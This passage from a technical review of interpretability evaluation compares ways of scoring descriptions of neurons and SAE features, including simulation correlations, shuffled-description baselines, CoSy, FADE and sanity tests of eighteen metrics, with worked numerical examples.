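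A rule's success also does not show that the language models used the same clue. Few passages can test this for the middle token, because it is nearly always marked in activating passages and unmarked in silent ones. For each scorer, Chen found 16 exceptions. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages whose middle token was unmarked, and they rejected all five silent passages whose middle token was marked. They seem to have ignored whether the middle token was marked, though 16 passages are limited evidence. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Their scores were somewhat higher on features where the rule based on that number also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but features with sharp, clear activations might be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

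The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's passages activate a feature, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model reached 0.438 when trained without any descriptions, so most of the correlation did not require descriptions. When Chen tested the model trained with descriptions on passages cut at random positions, its correlation fell to 0.193.

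Chen tested whether the clues change how features rank, using 49 features and Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for fixed answer options instead of writing text. Jev simulated activations on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on new passages cut at random positions. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, higher than the 0.51 between the centred scores and a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token. By the criterion set in advance, these results did not show that the position clue reorders the features. However, in trials on artificial data, the test reliably detected reordering only when the position clue supplied most of the score, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

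Jev's average correlation did fall, from 0.478 on centred passages to 0.331 on the others. The new passages were also longer, and more of them were silent, so the clue may not explain the whole drop. Chen's paper is a single-author preprint, and nearly all its fuzzing evidence comes from one SAE. For now, it gives good reason to distrust comparisons of scores between pipelines, but not to discard rankings of features within a single pipeline.

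### Knowing the passage without knowing the token

In OpenAI's simulation tests, the score pools tokens from top and random passages, so a simulator can get part of the score by recognising which passages activate the neuron, even if it can't identify the tokens responsible.

An invented example with two four-token passages illustrates the effect. The neuron is active on one token in passage A and on none in passage B.

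| | Passage A | Passage B | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| Prediction of the right token | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Prediction for the whole passage | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 |
| Prediction of a wrong token | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.14 |

The pooled correlation splits exactly into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

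The first part comes from differences within passages, and r_w is the correlation that remains after subtracting each passage's mean from its tokens' values. The second part comes from differences between passages, and r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted passage means, weighted by passage length. η² is the share of variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

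In the example, η² is 1/7. The whole-passage prediction does not vary within passages, so η̂ is 1 and the first part is zero. Its score is therefore η, or 0.38, which is the highest possible score for a prediction that gives every token in a passage the same value. The wrong-token prediction gains 0.14 for being in the right passage but loses 0.29 for being in the wrong place within it.

Chen computed η for 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons and found an average of 0.288. Predicting each passage's true mean activation for every token in it would therefore easily beat GPT-4's simulator, which scored 0.160. Another rule needs no activations, because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first. It predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 elsewhere. This rule scores 0.227 and beats GPT-4's simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons.

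Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data. GPT-4 also received each passage in a separate prompt, without information about their order, so it can't have used the clue. The comparison shows that a pooled score of 0.160 is weak evidence of success at predicting individual tokens, since a rule that ignores the tokens and only separates the top passages from the random ones can score higher.

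The split also helps in comparing simulators. With GPT-4's descriptions and the same passages, Jev scored 0.197, or 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and 0.010 from differences within them, so most of the apparent improvement was in recognising active passages. Jev had no lead in rank correlation. Its training data, which the company has not disclosed, may have included OpenAI's files.

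### What shuffled descriptions add

An explanation-free rule shows what score can be reached without a description, but not whether a particular scorer uses the description it is given. Researchers can test this by giving the scorer another feature's description and changing nothing else. The table compares this shuffled baseline, the real descriptions and the best explanation-free rule on the same items. Detection scores are balanced accuracies, and the other rows are correlations.

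| Scorer and test | Real description | Shuffled description | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, detection, Neuronpedia passages | 0.803 | 0.504 | no marks to read |
| Jev, simulation, passages cut at random positions | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simulation, the same passages | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Jev, simulation, OpenAI's sets | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |

In every row the score falls sharply when the description is wrong, so both models use the descriptions. On the passages cut at random positions, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 comes from differences within passages, which is good evidence that the descriptions help to predict individual tokens. The Llama result is weaker because a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position separately for each feature scores 0.171 there, and Llama's lead over it is too small to rule out chance.

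The last row shows why one control can't replace the other. Jev uses the descriptions of OpenAI's neurons, yet scores lower than the rule that only uses the order of the passages. Chen therefore asks both that the scorer beat the best explanation-free rule and that a shuffled description lower its score to that rule's level or below.

Even a low score with shuffled descriptions does not completely rule out that the scorer uses the marks as a clue. When the description is of the wrong feature, the scorer may find no matching words and answer "no" to everything, whatever the marks look like. It might still rely on the marks when the description roughly fits and the decision is close.

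Chen also cites work by Paulo and Belrose that evaluates SAE features without descriptions. The explainer and its wording therefore don't affect the score, but the score rates the feature, so users can't use it to check whether the description they see is right.

A description that is too broad can also beat the shuffled baseline easily. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" will still score far higher than a shuffled description.

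## Generated test inputs: CoSy, FADE and output-based scores

Detection, fuzzing and simulation start from existing texts. In other tests, a language model or an image generator produces new inputs from the description. Researchers run these through the network and compare the unit's activations with those on control inputs. Huang and colleagues had already done this in their audit with sentences generated by GPT-3.5. The approach needs no labelled data and can supply many examples of concepts that are rare in ordinary datasets.

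### How CoSy scores a description

In *CoSy*, Kopf and colleagues apply this idea to image networks. For each description, they:

1. Put the description into a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" and have Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, draw 50 pictures.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and average the unit's activation map to get one number per image. The control set is normally the validation set of the network's own image collection.
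3. Compare the two groups of activations.

They use two formulas for the comparison. If a₁ … aₙ are the activations on the control photographs and b₁ … bₘ those on the generated pictures, then

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢ < bⱼ] / (n × m),

MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the control activations. AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. MAD, the mean activation difference, is 0 when the two groups have the same average and has no upper limit.

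Suppose the control activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and two generated pictures give 1.5 and 2.5. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so AUC is 0.875. The means differ by 1 and s is 0.82, so MAD is 1.2. If the second picture gave 25 instead of 2.5, AUC would not change, but MAD would rise to 15.

### Checks on the generated pictures

The scores mean little if the generated images don't look like what the description names. Kopf and colleagues generated images of 50 ImageNet classes with two generators and five prompts, then used CLIP to compare them with photographs of the same classes. Stable Diffusion XL with the close-up prompt produced the closest match, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for "a painting of [concept]". For a dataset of scenes, the simpler "photo of [concept]" worked best, so they used it for networks that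 classify places.

They also checked how four ImageNet classifiers respond to generated pictures. The output neuron for a class was slightly more active on the pictures than on photographs of the class, but the two ranges of activation largely overlapped. When they scored 50 output neurons in each network, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct class names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to zero for random ones. Changing the generator's random seed made almost no difference to the AUC.

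CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an arbitrary one. The checks are less informative about nearly correct descriptions, because none of the names tested was slightly too broad or too narrow for its neuron.

### How MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT fared

The main comparison covers hidden neurons and three description methods, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which gives a neuron the label with the highest AUC on a set of labelled images. It needs class labels but no object outlines, and it can combine labels into formulas. Because AUC is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard measure for comparing two groups, INVERT can also test whether a match could be due to chance.

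The table gives averages over 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each network.

| Network | MILAN, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | INVERT, AUC | MILAN, MAD | CLIP-Dissect, MAD | INVERT, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
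| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet50, places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC in four networks and ties for first in a fifth, but CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in five of the six networks. Their mean AUCs are 0.88 and 0.89. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT may benefit from selecting labels by the same measure that CoSy uses to judge them. Most of the AUC differences between the two methods are small compared with the variation between neurons, so the table gives little reason to prefer either.

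MILAN's mean AUC of 0.56 is close to chance, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its descriptions are almost random. MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and Kopf and colleagues think the generator's difficulty with such phrases contributes a lot to the low scores. A neuron could respond to white areas but not to the images Stable Diffusion XL generates when prompted for a realistic close-up of "white areas". However, one of MILAN's descriptions is "nothing", which no generator could turn into a useful test image.

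All methods scored lower in the early layers of ResNet18. Neurons there respond to simple patterns, but the methods mostly gave them more complex descriptions. Here too, poor pictures would lower the score just as poor descriptions would.

### A cat neuron described as "black cat"

Suppose a neuron responds equally to all cats and to nothing else, apart from slight random variation. Its description is "black cat". The control set has 50,000 photographs, of which 250 show cats, and 25 of those cats are black.

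Every picture generated from the description "black cat" shows a black cat and activates the neuron. Each one outranks all 49,750 photographs without cats and about half of the 250 with cats, so the AUC is 0.9975. The correct description, "cat", gets the same score. But "black cat" fits only 25 of the 250 photographs that activate the neuron, so its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

A description that is too broad scores much lower. If the description is "animal" and one generated picture in 20 shows a cat, AUC is about 0.52. Generated inputs are good at exposing low precision, because some pictures that fit the description don't activate the unit, but they are poor at exposing low recall, because the generator never draws what the description leaves out. The tabby cats in the control set count against "black cat", but they make up less than half a per cent of the set. If the control set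 contained only cats of other colours, its AUC would drop to 0.5.

If the neuron responds a little more strongly to black cats than to other cats, the narrow description "black cat" even has a higher MAD than "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues later measured this bias towards narrow descriptions, along with the biases of other metrics.

Bykov and colleagues had found the same tendency with labelled images. The labels with the highest AUC were usually single classes that cover few images. They therefore required a label to cover a minimum share of the dataset, which lowered the AUC. For one ResNet18 neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3 per cent of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum share of 1 per cent, INVERT returned a formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covers 1.6 per cent and has an AUC of 0.82. The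 minimum prevents very narrow labels, but the researcher has to choose it without guidance from the neuron's activations.

### FADE's four metrics

*FADE*, by Puri and colleagues, combines generated texts with natural ones to score descriptions of neurons and SAE features in language models. Another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, writes the generated texts and rates the natural ones.

Clarity measures whether the description is specific enough to produce texts that activate the feature. The formula is |2 × AUC − 1|, where the AUC compares the feature's activations on the generated texts with those on a large sample of natural sentences. A clarity of 0.57 corresponds to an AUC of 0.785. Because of the absolute value, a description also scores well if its texts reliably lower the activation, so the metric works for neurons that encode something through negative values.

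Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural sentences alone. FADE takes 50 of the sentences with the strongest activations and 450 from lower ranges. The rating model labels each one by whether it expresses the described concept clearly, partly or not at all, and FADE discards the "partly" cases.

Purity uses the same ratings but a different formula, average precision. FADE ranks the sentences from highest to lowest activation. For each sentence that fits the description, it computes the share of sentences up to and including that one that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of three sentences fit, purity is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. Although the formula is called average precision, each share is a form of recall, because it is the part of the unit's strong activity that the description covers.

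Faithfulness measures the effect on the model's output. FADE multiplies the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50, lets the model continue 50 texts for 30 tokens each, and has the rating model judge how many continuations express the concept. With R₀ as the share when the feature is set to zero and Rₘₐₓ as the highest share for any factor,

faithfulness = (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 − R₀).

If 2 per cent of continuations express the concept at a factor of zero and 20 per cent do so at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.18. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text descriptions with a structured language, uses all four metrics.

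The value of having several metrics is that different faults lower different scores.

| Fault | Example or sign | Metrics that drop |
|---|---|---|
| Description is too unspecific to produce activating texts | "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" | clarity |
| Feature also responds to many unrelated words | "each" | clarity and purity |
| Description covers only the feature's main concept | strong activations on other topics | purity |
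| Description is much too broad | fits many sentences with weak activations | responsiveness and purity |

The "belt" case shows why generated texts are useful. The description "belt" scores well on natural text because the sentences that activate the feature most strongly all contain the word, which rarely appears in a few hundred other sentences. But a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, and those texts don't activate the feature.

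Natural text can show that "black cat" is too narrow a description. If researchers rated photographs in the same way, the images with the strongest activations would all show cats, and if one in ten showed a black cat, purity would be 0.1. High clarity with low purity therefore suggests that the description leaves something out. To find out whether the missing part is closely related, like cats of other colours, or a second, unrelated meaning, someone has to read the sentences that activate the neuron but do not fit the description.

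Puri and colleagues used FADE to score the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had published for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. These results agree with the low recall in the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL.

On FADE's metrics, SAE features in Gemma 2 2B had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Clarity fell to 0.46 for a larger SAE with 65,000 features. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE splits concepts more finely, which makes it harder to find wording exact enough to trigger a feature.

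### Amplifying a feature and reading the output

FADE's faithfulness metric belongs to a second group of tests, which change the unit's activation instead of only measuring it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pair an output-based test of this kind with an input-based one, and a description passes or fails each.

For the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have the higher mean activation. This test is lenient, because a sparse feature needs to activate on only one of the first five sentences if it stays at zero on the other five. But if the feature is zero on all ten, the means are equal and the description fails, so guessed descriptions can pass far less than 50 per cent of the time.

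The output-based test works as follows:

1. Give the model open-ended prompts such as "I think" and let it write up to 25 tokens while holding the feature at a fixed high or low activation.
2. Do the same for two other, randomly chosen features. Choose the strength of each intervention so that the model's next-token probabilities shift by a set amount, since too weak a push has no visible effect and too strong a one produces gibberish.
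3. Show a judge, GPT-4o-mini, the description and the three sets of texts. The description passes if the judge picks the set from the right feature.

Guessing succeeds a third of the time, so a pass for one feature is weak evidence, and only averages over many features are informative. The judge seems adequate because, in a test with 100 features, it compared well enough with three graduate students to justify using it in their place.

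The same study compared descriptions from three sources: texts that activate the feature, the tokens that the feature's output weights promote most, and the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified. The table gives pass rates in per cent for three groups of SAE features. Residual features come from the running vector that each layer adds to, and MLP features come from the output of the layers that contain the neurons.

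| Source of the description | Llama-3.1-8B MLP, input | output | GPT-2 small residual, input | output | GPT-2 small MLP, input | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Output weights | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Effect of amplification | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, one description | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
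| Three descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

### Where input and output scores disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that descriptions from activating texts do better on the input test and the other two kinds do better on the output test, often by wide margins. The table strongly supports the claim about the input test. The evidence for the output claim is much weaker for these features, because the output scores differ by at most about 4 points and descriptions from activating texts sometimes score higher. The advantage on the output test is clearer for other features in the study, especially residual features of Gemma 2. Descriptions that combine all the evidence have higher input scores in every group, so knowing what a feature promotes can also help to describe what activates it.

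*FADE* found a similar split among four kinds of description. A bare list of the ten tokens that a feature's weights promote most scored highest on faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for the others) but lowest on clarity (0.38). Descriptions based on texts that activate the feature scored highest on clarity (0.57), though Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine the prompts for these.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses generated test inputs to train a language model that reads a feature's vector directly and writes a description of it. Another model writes four texts from each candidate description, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them. The explainer then learns to prefer higher-scoring candidates.

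He and colleagues evaluated the results with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two tests and with "generative accuracy", the share of ten new sentences that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. On 300 features of Llama-3.1-8B, generative accuracy rose from 34 per cent with Neuronpedia's default descriptions to 58 per cent, the input score from 49 to 68 per cent, and the output score from 69 to 76. The training rewards something close to the first two measures, so the output gain is more independent evidence. But it is the smallest gain, and the 95 per cent interval for the advantage over GPT-5's descriptions runs from 0 to 12 points.

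When He and colleagues trained for activation and let the explainer choose among more candidates per feature, from two up to ten, generative accuracy rose, the input score stayed about the same and the output score fell. They attribute the drop to descriptions that name specific triggers and lose the feature's wider meaning. The training signal therefore has the "black cat" problem built in. Before training, one feature's description was "references to naval ships and their specifications", which had a generative accuracy of 0. After training, the description was about shipbuilding and commissioning, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy, including cancellation and fate information", and scored 1. The first description was clearly too broad, but the second's perfect score doesn't establish that the feature has anything to do with the Royal Navy in particular.

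The two scores also diverged with depth. In Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer's input score stayed above 80 per cent in the late layers, while its output score fell to its lowest point nine tenths of the way through the network. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from output weights did better on the output test in later layers than in early ones. The drop may therefore come from what SAEExplainer's descriptions leave out, rather than from late features having effects that are hard to describe, although the two studies used different features and descriptions.

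### Generator errors, unnatural inputs and prompt wording

A generated input can fail to activate a unit because the generator misinterprets the description or cannot produce what it describes. *CoSy* recommends checking whether the concept occurs in the generator's training data and using a specialised generator for unusual subjects. It also argues that when a description is too vague to draw, the failure reflects the description's quality. That is fair for a description like "similar patterns", but less so for a simple visual property that a person would recognise at once.

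Generated inputs can also be too uniform. Images of the same class made with the close-up prompt had an average CLIP cosine similarity of 0.89 to each other, compared with 0.84 for the "photo of" prompt, while their similarity to real photographs was only 0.01 higher. The close-up prompt therefore tests the description in a narrower range of situations.

Texts written to activate a feature may be unlike anything in ordinary data. In one example from He and colleagues, a single sentence contains five terms from the Dart programming language, and the feature's activation reaches 135.5, compared with a previous recorded maximum of 80.6. They see such results as confirming the description. But a sentence that contains every term in the description can't show which of them are needed to activate the feature, or how it behaves when they occur separately.

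The wording of the prompt given to the writing model affects what a pass means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell the model to take the description literally, include its words, and write sentences it is confident will activate the feature, even if they do not cover every group the description mentions. A description that lists three things can therefore pass when only one is right. FADE's prompt requires variety in style, length and context, and does not require the concept to appear by name, which makes it a harder test of the description's meaning. To keep the explainer from exploiting the quirks of a single prompt, He and colleagues used different prompts for training and evaluation.

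Control inputs need similar care. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' neutral sentences have to be completely unrelated to the description, which makes them easy to tell apart from the sentences meant to fit it. Puri and colleagues also worry that a model told to avoid a topic may write about it anyway. They draw their controls from natural text instead. An occasional control that fits the description has little effect on AUC, as with the 250 cats among 50,000 photographs in the earlier example.

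Rating natural text also introduces errors. GPT-4o judged that about 243,000 sentences did not express a given concept and that only 20,000 clearly did. The smaller GPT-4o-mini agreed on 93 per cent of the 243,000, but the remaining 7 per cent amount to about 16,000 sentences. Those that GPT-4o-mini rated "partly" are excluded, but any that it rated "clearly" distort responsiveness and purity.

Natural text also cannot be used to test a feature that never activates in the available data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and built test inputs from the features' output-side descriptions and tokens. These inputs activated 62 per cent of the residual features and 9 per cent of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the input was a start-of-text marker and one token, while sentences written by a language model worked in only 12 per cent. The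 experiment shows that many dead features can be activated, but a two-token string is weak evidence of what activates them in ordinary text.

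## Two sanity tests applied to eighteen metrics

For a neuron that responds to all cats, the description "black cat" can score as high as "cat" on CoSy's AUC, and "animal" gets a perfect recall score. Oikarinen and colleagues built two general tests from cases like these. They start with a description they assume is correct, make it too narrow or too broad by randomly changing its labels, and check whether the score falls. They tested 18 metrics, including those used in the 19 earlier evaluations they had expressed in a common notation and some standard statistics those evaluations had not used.

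### How the tests work

Suppose m of the n inputs in the probing dataset fit the correct description. The concept vector has a 1 for each of these and a 0 for the rest.

- The missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability 0.5. The altered description fits about half of the inputs it should.
- The extra-labels test keeps every 1 and changes each 0 to 1 with probability m / (n − m). The altered description fits about twice as many inputs as it should.

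The unit's activations stay the same. If c′ is the altered concept vector and s is the metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change in score is

Δs = s(a, c′) − s(a, c).

In both tests, a sound metric's score should fall by more than 0.001 on over 90 per cent of units. Correlation normally runs from −1 to 1, so the rescaling halves any drop in its score.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on eight groups of real units. These were output neurons of two image classifiers, hidden neurons of two image classifiers, two sets of units trained to detect attributes of birds such as wing colour, and output neurons of two GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. The correct description of an output neuron is its class or token. For a hidden neuron, they used the class label with the highest IoU as the correct description. They also simulated ideal units, which are active on exactly the inputs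 that fit their description. These units were active on anywhere from one input in 10,000 to about half of all inputs.

### Results for the eighteen metrics

Two of the metrics need a short definition. Cosine similarity is

Σ aᵢcᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ cᵢ²),

which is the Pearson correlation without the step that subtracts the means. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, lowers a threshold on the concept vector step by step and counts the inputs above it as fitting. With Rᵢ and Pᵢ for recall and precision at step i, it equals Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)Pᵢ.

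AUC, AUPRC and balanced accuracy each appear in two versions, because either the unit's activity or the concept can be the value to predict. CoSy and INVERT use the version of AUC that ranks inputs by activation. The table gives the average percentage of real units for which the score fell by more than 0.001.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99 | 100 | passes |
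| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 | passes |
| AUPRC, inputs ranked by description | 96 | 99 | passes |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | passes |
| IoU | 94 | 100 | passes |
| Recall | 99 | 0 | misses too-broad descriptions |
| Balanced accuracy, active and silent inputs | 99 | 54 | misses too-broad descriptions |
| AUC, inputs ranked by description | 95 | 59 | misses too-broad descriptions |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88 | 60 | misses too-broad descriptions |
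| Precision | 46 | 100 | misses too-narrow descriptions |
| Balanced accuracy, fitting and other inputs | 64 | 100 | misses too-narrow descriptions |
| AUC, inputs ranked by activation | 53 | 100 | misses too-narrow descriptions |
| Mean activation difference | 60 | 99 | misses too-narrow descriptions |
| Accuracy | 24 | 70 | fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64 | 49 | fails both |
| Spearman, top-and-random sampling | 80 | 60 | fails both |
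| Weighted mutual information | 96 | 59 | inconclusive |
| AUPRC, inputs ranked by activation | 99 | 96 | inconclusive |

Precision falls on 46 per cent of units in the missing-labels test, but this reflects chance rather than partial success. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so with one random draw per unit it rises about as often as it falls. On the ideal units, precision stays at exactly 1.

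The result for weighted mutual information depends on λ, the weight of its second term. In the extra-labels test, the score fell for nearly all ImageNet output neurons but for none of the GPT-2 neurons. With λ = 0 the metric ranks descriptions by recall, which would produce the GPT-2 result. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that small values of λ caused the failures, and they advise against the metric because the right λ is hard to choose in practice. The version of AUPRC that ranks inputs by activation failed only on ideal units that were active on half of all inputs.

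The passing metrics pass on average, but not in every group. Oikarinen and colleagues say on their project page that the 90 per cent criterion applies to each setting. But in the missing-labels test on the output neurons of a place-classification network, F1 and IoU scores fell for only 57 per cent of neurons, and AUPRC scores for 84 per cent.

The activation threshold may explain the F1 and IoU figures. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned it separately for each metric, and it may have left only about four active images per neuron in this group. If 100 images fit the class name and all four active ones are among them, F1 is 8/104, or 0.08. If the test then deletes half of the labels but three of the four active images keep theirs, F1 rises to 6/54, or 0.11. With four active images, F1 would fall on slightly more than half of the neurons, as reported. Deleting labels always lowers F1 and IoU on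 average, so the exception probably reflects an extreme threshold and a single random draw.

### Why rare units cause most of the failures

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and every activation is either 0 or 1. The correct description fits exactly those 100 inputs and scores 1 on every metric below. A description that is too broad fits those 100 and another 100 on which the unit is inactive. One that is too narrow fits only 50 of the active inputs.

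| Metric | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy, active and silent inputs | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| AUC, inputs ranked by description | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| AUC, inputs ranked by activation | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

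The neuron is silent on half of the inputs that fit the too-broad description, yet balanced accuracy drops by only 0.0005, because it counts these 100 errors as a share of all 99,900 inputs on which the neuron is silent. F1 and IoU leave out true negatives, so the 100 errors are weighed only against the 100 correct positive predictions.

Oikarinen and colleagues derived the general formulas for ideal units. If a unit is active on a share γ of the inputs, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)). The drop is 0.056 for a unit active on a tenth of the inputs and shrinks towards zero as activations become rarer. F1 drops by a third and IoU by a half, however often the unit is active.

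The real units follow the same pattern. Each bird attribute in the tests applies to at least 5 per cent of the images, whereas an ImageNet class covers 0.1 per cent. In the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy decreased for all the concept neurons of one bird model but for only 24 per cent of ImageNet output neurons. The AUC that ranks inputs by description decreased for 100 and 30 per cent of them, respectively.

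Top-and-random sampling fails because it rarely includes any of the wrongly labelled inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the 0.2 per cent with the highest activations and 25 from the whole dataset. In the example, the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one of the 100 extra ones is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or 2.5 per cent. Otherwise the too-broad description normally gets the same score as the correct one. The same formula accounts for the results on ideal units:

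| Unit active on | Chance of drawing an extra input | Share of runs in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Spearman correlation fails on the ideal units for a more technical reason, the handling of ties. Most values are tied because both lists contain only zeros and ones. If tied values share their average rank, as is usual, Spearman correlation equals Pearson correlation on such lists and would pass. But for units active on 1 per cent of inputs, deleting labels lowered Spearman correlation by only 0.008, compared with 0.147 for Pearson. The calculation must therefore have given tied inputs different ranks, so the arbitrary order of the silent inputs determined most of the score. Real units have graded activations, but the order of the many inputs that barely activate them still has a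 large influence.

Although the drop is very small, balanced accuracy still ranks the correct description first in the example, with 1 against 0.9995, and it would do so reliably if every label were right. The test result also depends on the minimum drop that counts as a success. Lowering that minimum from 0.001 to 0.0001 would have raised balanced accuracy's success rate on ImageNet output neurons in the extra-labels test from 23 to 99.8 per cent.

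Oikarinen and colleagues reply with a stricter definition, under which a metric passes if its score drops by at least some fixed amount, however rare the concept is. F1 passes with any minimum drop below one third, but balanced accuracy fails however small the minimum, because its drop shrinks to zero as the concept gets rarer. This is a good reason to distrust balanced accuracy for SAE features, which may be active on fewer than one input in 1,000, but a weaker objection for units active on a tenth of the inputs.

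### Neurons with known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric distinguishes correct descriptions from wrong ones. They used units whose concept is known, mostly output neurons, and scored every pairing of a neuron with a description from a list, over a million pairs. They ranked the pairs by score and used AUPRC, which is also one of the metrics tested, to measure how well the ranking placed correct pairs above wrong ones. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every wrong one, and guessing gives almost 0.

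The paper's main text and appendix both refer to ten settings, but a table caption refers to eight. The averages match the results for all ten. The next table shows these averages and the results for three of the settings, which all use the same ImageNet classifier. The last two of these settings add 400 units for broader categories to the 1,000 class neurons. The labels in the final column come from SigLIP, the model that matches images with text.

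| Metric | Mean of ten settings | 1,000 classes | With broader categories | With broader categories, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.699 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.643 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 | 0.616 |
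| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.127 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.576 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The five metrics that passed the sanity tests have the highest averages, followed closely by precision and balanced accuracy. But the averages understate how badly recall does when the wrong descriptions include ones that are slightly too broad. When the wrong descriptions are just other classes, almost any metric succeeds. When they also include broader categories, recall drops from 0.999 to 0.083, because a neuron for spaniels can have full recall for "spaniel", "dog" and "animal" alike.

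However, correlation came second to AUPRC in all three settings where SigLIP labelled images for the ImageNet or places classifiers. This matters because researchers who describe hidden neurons usually have to rely on a model's labels.

The test also requires scores to be comparable between neurons, since it ranks all pairs together. The mean activation difference, as Oikarinen and colleagues define it, grows with the size of a neuron's activations, so it can rank the descriptions of each neuron correctly and still do badly on this test. CoSy's version divides by the spread of the control activations, which should reduce this problem. Choosing between two descriptions of the same neuron does not require scores that are comparable between neurons.

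Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these results, because output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. They are more confident in the sanity tests, whose outcome they can explain mathematically for any type of unit.

### Metrics that pass and still fail

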